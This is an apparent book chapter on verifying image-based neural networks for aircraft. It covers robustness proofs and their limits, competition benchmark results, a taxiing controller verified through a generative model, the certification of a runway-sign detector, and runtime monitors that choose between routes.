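Suppose that in a camera image, grass has brightness 0.2 and the runway 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the camera moves slightly and the runway's edge shifts by one pixel, every pixel along the edge changes from 0.2 to 0.8. To cover both pictures, the bounds must include every value from 0.2 to 0.8 for each of these pixels, independently of the others. Along an edge 100 pixels long, that includes many ragged patterns that a real runway would not produce. If the network fails on any of them, the proof fails, even if the network is right about both real pictures.

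Wider bounds make this worse, because bounds loose enough to include a runway by day and by night would also include pictures of an empty field. "Runway" would be the wrong answer for those pictures, so a correct network could not satisfy the property.

In practice, an image shows a runway if a competent person looking at it would say so. Engineers can capture this judgement by labelling thousands of examples, but they cannot turn it into inequalities that a verifier could use.

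Proofs about images therefore stay local, as EASA remarked, and cover only small changes to one labelled image. A colour photograph of a runway measuring 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may change by up to two in either direction, the proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,100 digits and too many to test individually. But all these images would look the same to a person, so the proof does not cover the runway in different weather or from another angle.

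Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns a camera that moves or turns inside a room. The bounds for each pixel are the highest and lowest values it takes during the movement. Ladner and colleagues give a shift of 0.00001 metres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots travels 0.00001 metres in about a millionth of a second.

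The required output can be hard to define as well. A detector returns many candidate boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the network returns 845 boxes for every image, and the property holds if at least one of them still finds the original object with enough confidence. This rules out a missed object, but other boxes could still report objects that aren't there, which could make an aircraft brake unnecessarily.

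### How far verifiers get with images

Even these narrow proofs often fail. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to resist small changes. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. For each network, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Images | Permitted change in each value | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved stable | Timed out |
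|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could prove less about it. It may be just as stable, since the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven. Training a network to withstand larger changes also lowers its accuracy. The network trained for changes of eight steps gets only 57% of the original photographs right, too few for use on an aircraft. These are research networks on deliberately difficult data, and a detector for a single kind of object could do much better, but a safety case would still need to explain every image that lacks a proof.

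The 2026 competition used 60 cases from these networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had previously timed out. With about six minutes per case, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, more than any other tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, found 11 counterexamples but produced no proofs.

The number of constants in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. These are some of the other 2026 results:

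| Network | Constants | Inputs | What the property varies | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | All inputs, within the property's bounds | 186 of 186 |
| Bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 2 to 16 inputs in the robustness cases | 62 of 62 |
| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | All inputs, within small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Pixel values, slightly | 160 of 200 |

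The best tools settled all but one case for the road-image networks, which are up to 5,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. A fifth of the cases for the CIFAR-100 networks remained unsettled, even though these networks are much smaller than the largest road-image ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed the easiest proofs beforehand. But the result fits how verifiers work: splitting the input ranges is practical with five inputs, but when 3,072 inputs can all vary, a verifier has to split on the network's many ReLUs instead.

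The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million constants and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has only six cases. Its network is smaller, with 1.8 million constants, but takes about 1.2 million inputs, which is closer to the output of a real camera.

α,β-CROWN's total scores are too high for it to have failed completely on either benchmark, so it must have settled at least one case in each. That is weak evidence of progress towards full-size images. A settled case may be a counterexample instead of a proof, and for VGGNet16 it may involve only one pixel.

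### A network in place of the camera

For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, engineers can avoid defining the taxiway in pixels. They care about the aircraft's position, which they can describe with two numbers, its distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between its heading and that line. A sensible property is that the controller steers left whenever the aircraft is well to the right of the line. This is difficult to prove because the controller receives an image instead of p and θ.

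Sydney Katz and colleagues bridged this gap in 2021, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (This is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the picture that the camera would take from a given position. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that goes from position to steering command:

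position → generated image → steering command

The controller is usually known as TaxiNet. Ladner and colleagues describe the joined network as having four inputs. Two are p and θ, and the other two, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, represent everything else that can change the picture.

The image is now an intermediate layer of the joined network, so nobody has to put bounds on its pixels. The joined network has fewer inputs than an ACAS Xu network, although it has 15 times as many constants. A verifier for neural networks can analyse the generator because it is made of the same kinds of layers as the controller. The verifier could not analyse a flight simulator, although a simulator could also produce pictures from positions.

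Arjomandbigdeli and Bak turned this network into a competition benchmark. They divide the possible positions into regions and approximate the network in each one by a linear formula. The verifier then has to show that the network's real output never strays from the formula by more than a stated margin. With invented numbers, the result for one region might be

steering angle = −0.7p − 0.4θ, give or take 0.5 degrees

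where positive angles mean right. If the aircraft is two metres to the right of the line and parallel to it, the command lies between 0.9 and 1.9 degrees to the left. It always steers back. At half a metre, the command lies between 0.85 degrees left and 0.15 degrees right, so the aircraft may drift outwards a little before it turns back. Engineers can follow the aircraft's motion over time with these simple formulas instead of the network, as in the closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu.

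The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Two numbers cannot describe every shadow, puddle, skid mark and parked vehicle on a taxiway. If the generator learned from pictures taken on clear mornings, its pictures will look like clear mornings, and the proof will not show what the controller does in the rain. The applicant would need real photographs and statistics to support the claim that the generated pictures are representative. ACAS Xu has an equivalent gap between its encounter model and real traffic, but engineers can at least list the quantities involved in an encounter.

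One way to narrow the gap is to measure how much real photographs differ from the nearest generated ones. If no pixel differs by more than a certain amount, the verifier could allow every pixel that much extra variation, and the proof would then cover the real photographs too. But the verifier would again have to handle thousands of independent inputs, with the same difficulties as in the image benchmarks.

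Rounding the inputs, which works so well for ACAS Xu, does not help here either. Engineers could run the joined network on every point in a grid of positions, but that would leave the points between them unchecked. The aircraft cannot round its position to a grid point before the controller runs, because the controller's only input is a photograph.

Counterexamples are also harder to interpret. In the benchmark with road images, a generator draws a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The two distances should agree. The best tools proved this in eight cases and refuted it in 12. A refutation may mean that the second network misjudged the distance, or that the generator drew the car in the wrong place. An engineer has to look at the picture to find out which network to retrain.

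Engineers can also leave the pictures out of the analysis. They test the camera network on labelled photographs, count how often it misjudges the position, and put these error rates into a model of the aircraft's motion. Suppose the network is wrong in 2% of photographs, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three wrong answers in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network is wrong on any three consecutive photographs is 0.02³, or eight in a million. But consecutive photographs look alike, so a shadow that causes one error will probably cause another a moment later. In the worst case the probability is close to 2%, 2,500 times higher. The result of a proof about such a model can therefore depend almost entirely on how the errors cluster, even if the mathematics is correct.

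### A runway-sign detector without proofs

Vision networks may reach aircraft sooner in roles where nobody asks for a proof. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, work through the certification of a hypothetical system that finds the signs beside runways and taxiways and reads them. The same network could serve in three roles:

| Role | Effect of a failure | Level |
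|---|---|---|
| Read signs aloud to the pilot | Minor, because the pilot can still see the sign | D |
| Warn at a "do not enter" sign, then brake | The pilot can override it | C |
| Guide an aircraft without a pilot | Possible runway incursion | B or A |

The detector is a version of YOLOv2, an object-detection network, and takes images of 128 by 128 pixels. Dmitriev and colleagues found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made their own with a flight simulator. A script placed the camera at varying distances, offsets and angles from signs at four airports. They kept 500 of about 1,000 images and held back 30% of those for testing. They also added about 50 real frames from public cockpit videos.

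A detection counts as correct if the network classifies the type of sign correctly and its bounding box overlaps the true one by more than half. The group arbitrarily set the requirement at 95%, and the detector scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

The group calls this score precision, but it divides the correct detections by the number of real signs, which most researchers call recall. False alarms don't affect it. A separate set of robustness tests checks for them with images of text on objects that are not signs. For signs in darkness or poor visibility, the detector passes if it finds the sign or reports nothing. A detector that never reported anything would pass all the robustness tests and fail all the normal ones, so both sets are needed.

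Fifty real frames are also too few to establish the requirement by themselves. If each showed one sign and the detector found them all, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate would be 5.8%, just above the permitted 5%. Getting the limit below 5% would take 59 such frames without a miss. The group acknowledges this and says it wanted to demonstrate the method, not test the detector exhaustively.

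At level D, DO-178C requires little more than this kind of evidence. Dmitriev et al. examine 11 development and verification objectives and conclude that a developer can meet all the necessary ones. They treat the training images as part of the requirements and have colleagues review them, which makes sense when nobody can define a sign any other way. Tests cover correct and robust behaviour. The remaining work, such as loading the software onto the aircraft's computer, is the same as for any other program.

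From level C upwards, developers must also verify low-level requirements and measure structural coverage, which reveal little about a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues are looking at several substitutes:

- a second, dissimilar system alongside the first, which could lower the required level from C to D;
- measures of how thoroughly the tests exercise the network's units;
- simulated scenarios, chosen by statistical methods to concentrate on difficult conditions;
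- a monitor that raises an alarm when units in the network take values outside the range seen in normal use.

None of these is a proof about what the detector recognises. A verifier could add evidence that the detector is stable around particular test images, but this would not supply the missing low-level requirements. Such a proof is not required at Level D and would not be enough at the higher levels.

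Cofer suggests describing the training data by scenario instead of by pixel. The script that generated the sign images already varies distance, angle and offset. Engineers could then check that the tests include, for example, every sign at every distance in both rain and sunshine, similar to counting data points in the boxes of the ACAS Xu grid. The check would show which conditions the tests had covered, but the network could still fail on an untested picture within one of them.

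### Checking the output instead

Engineers can limit what a network does when they cannot prove enough about it. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around an intruder. A separate monitor predicts where both aircraft will go, assesses the two routes and selects one. The scenarios included a moving patch of bad weather and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective.

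If the monitor and the backup planner are ordinary software, an applicant can certify them with established methods. The safety argument then depends mainly on them, and the network can be any size. The hybrid ACAS Xu controller by Damour and colleagues uses a similar switch, but its engineers work out where the network fails before flight, while this monitor has to check during flight.

To catch a network's errors, a monitor needs information that does not come from that network. For collision avoidance, it can use the intruder's reported position. For a sign detector, it could check each detected sign against an airport map and the aircraft's satellite position. But a map doesn't show a vehicle that has stopped on the runway, and if the camera is the only sensor that can detect the vehicle, a monitor cannot determine that the network has missed it.
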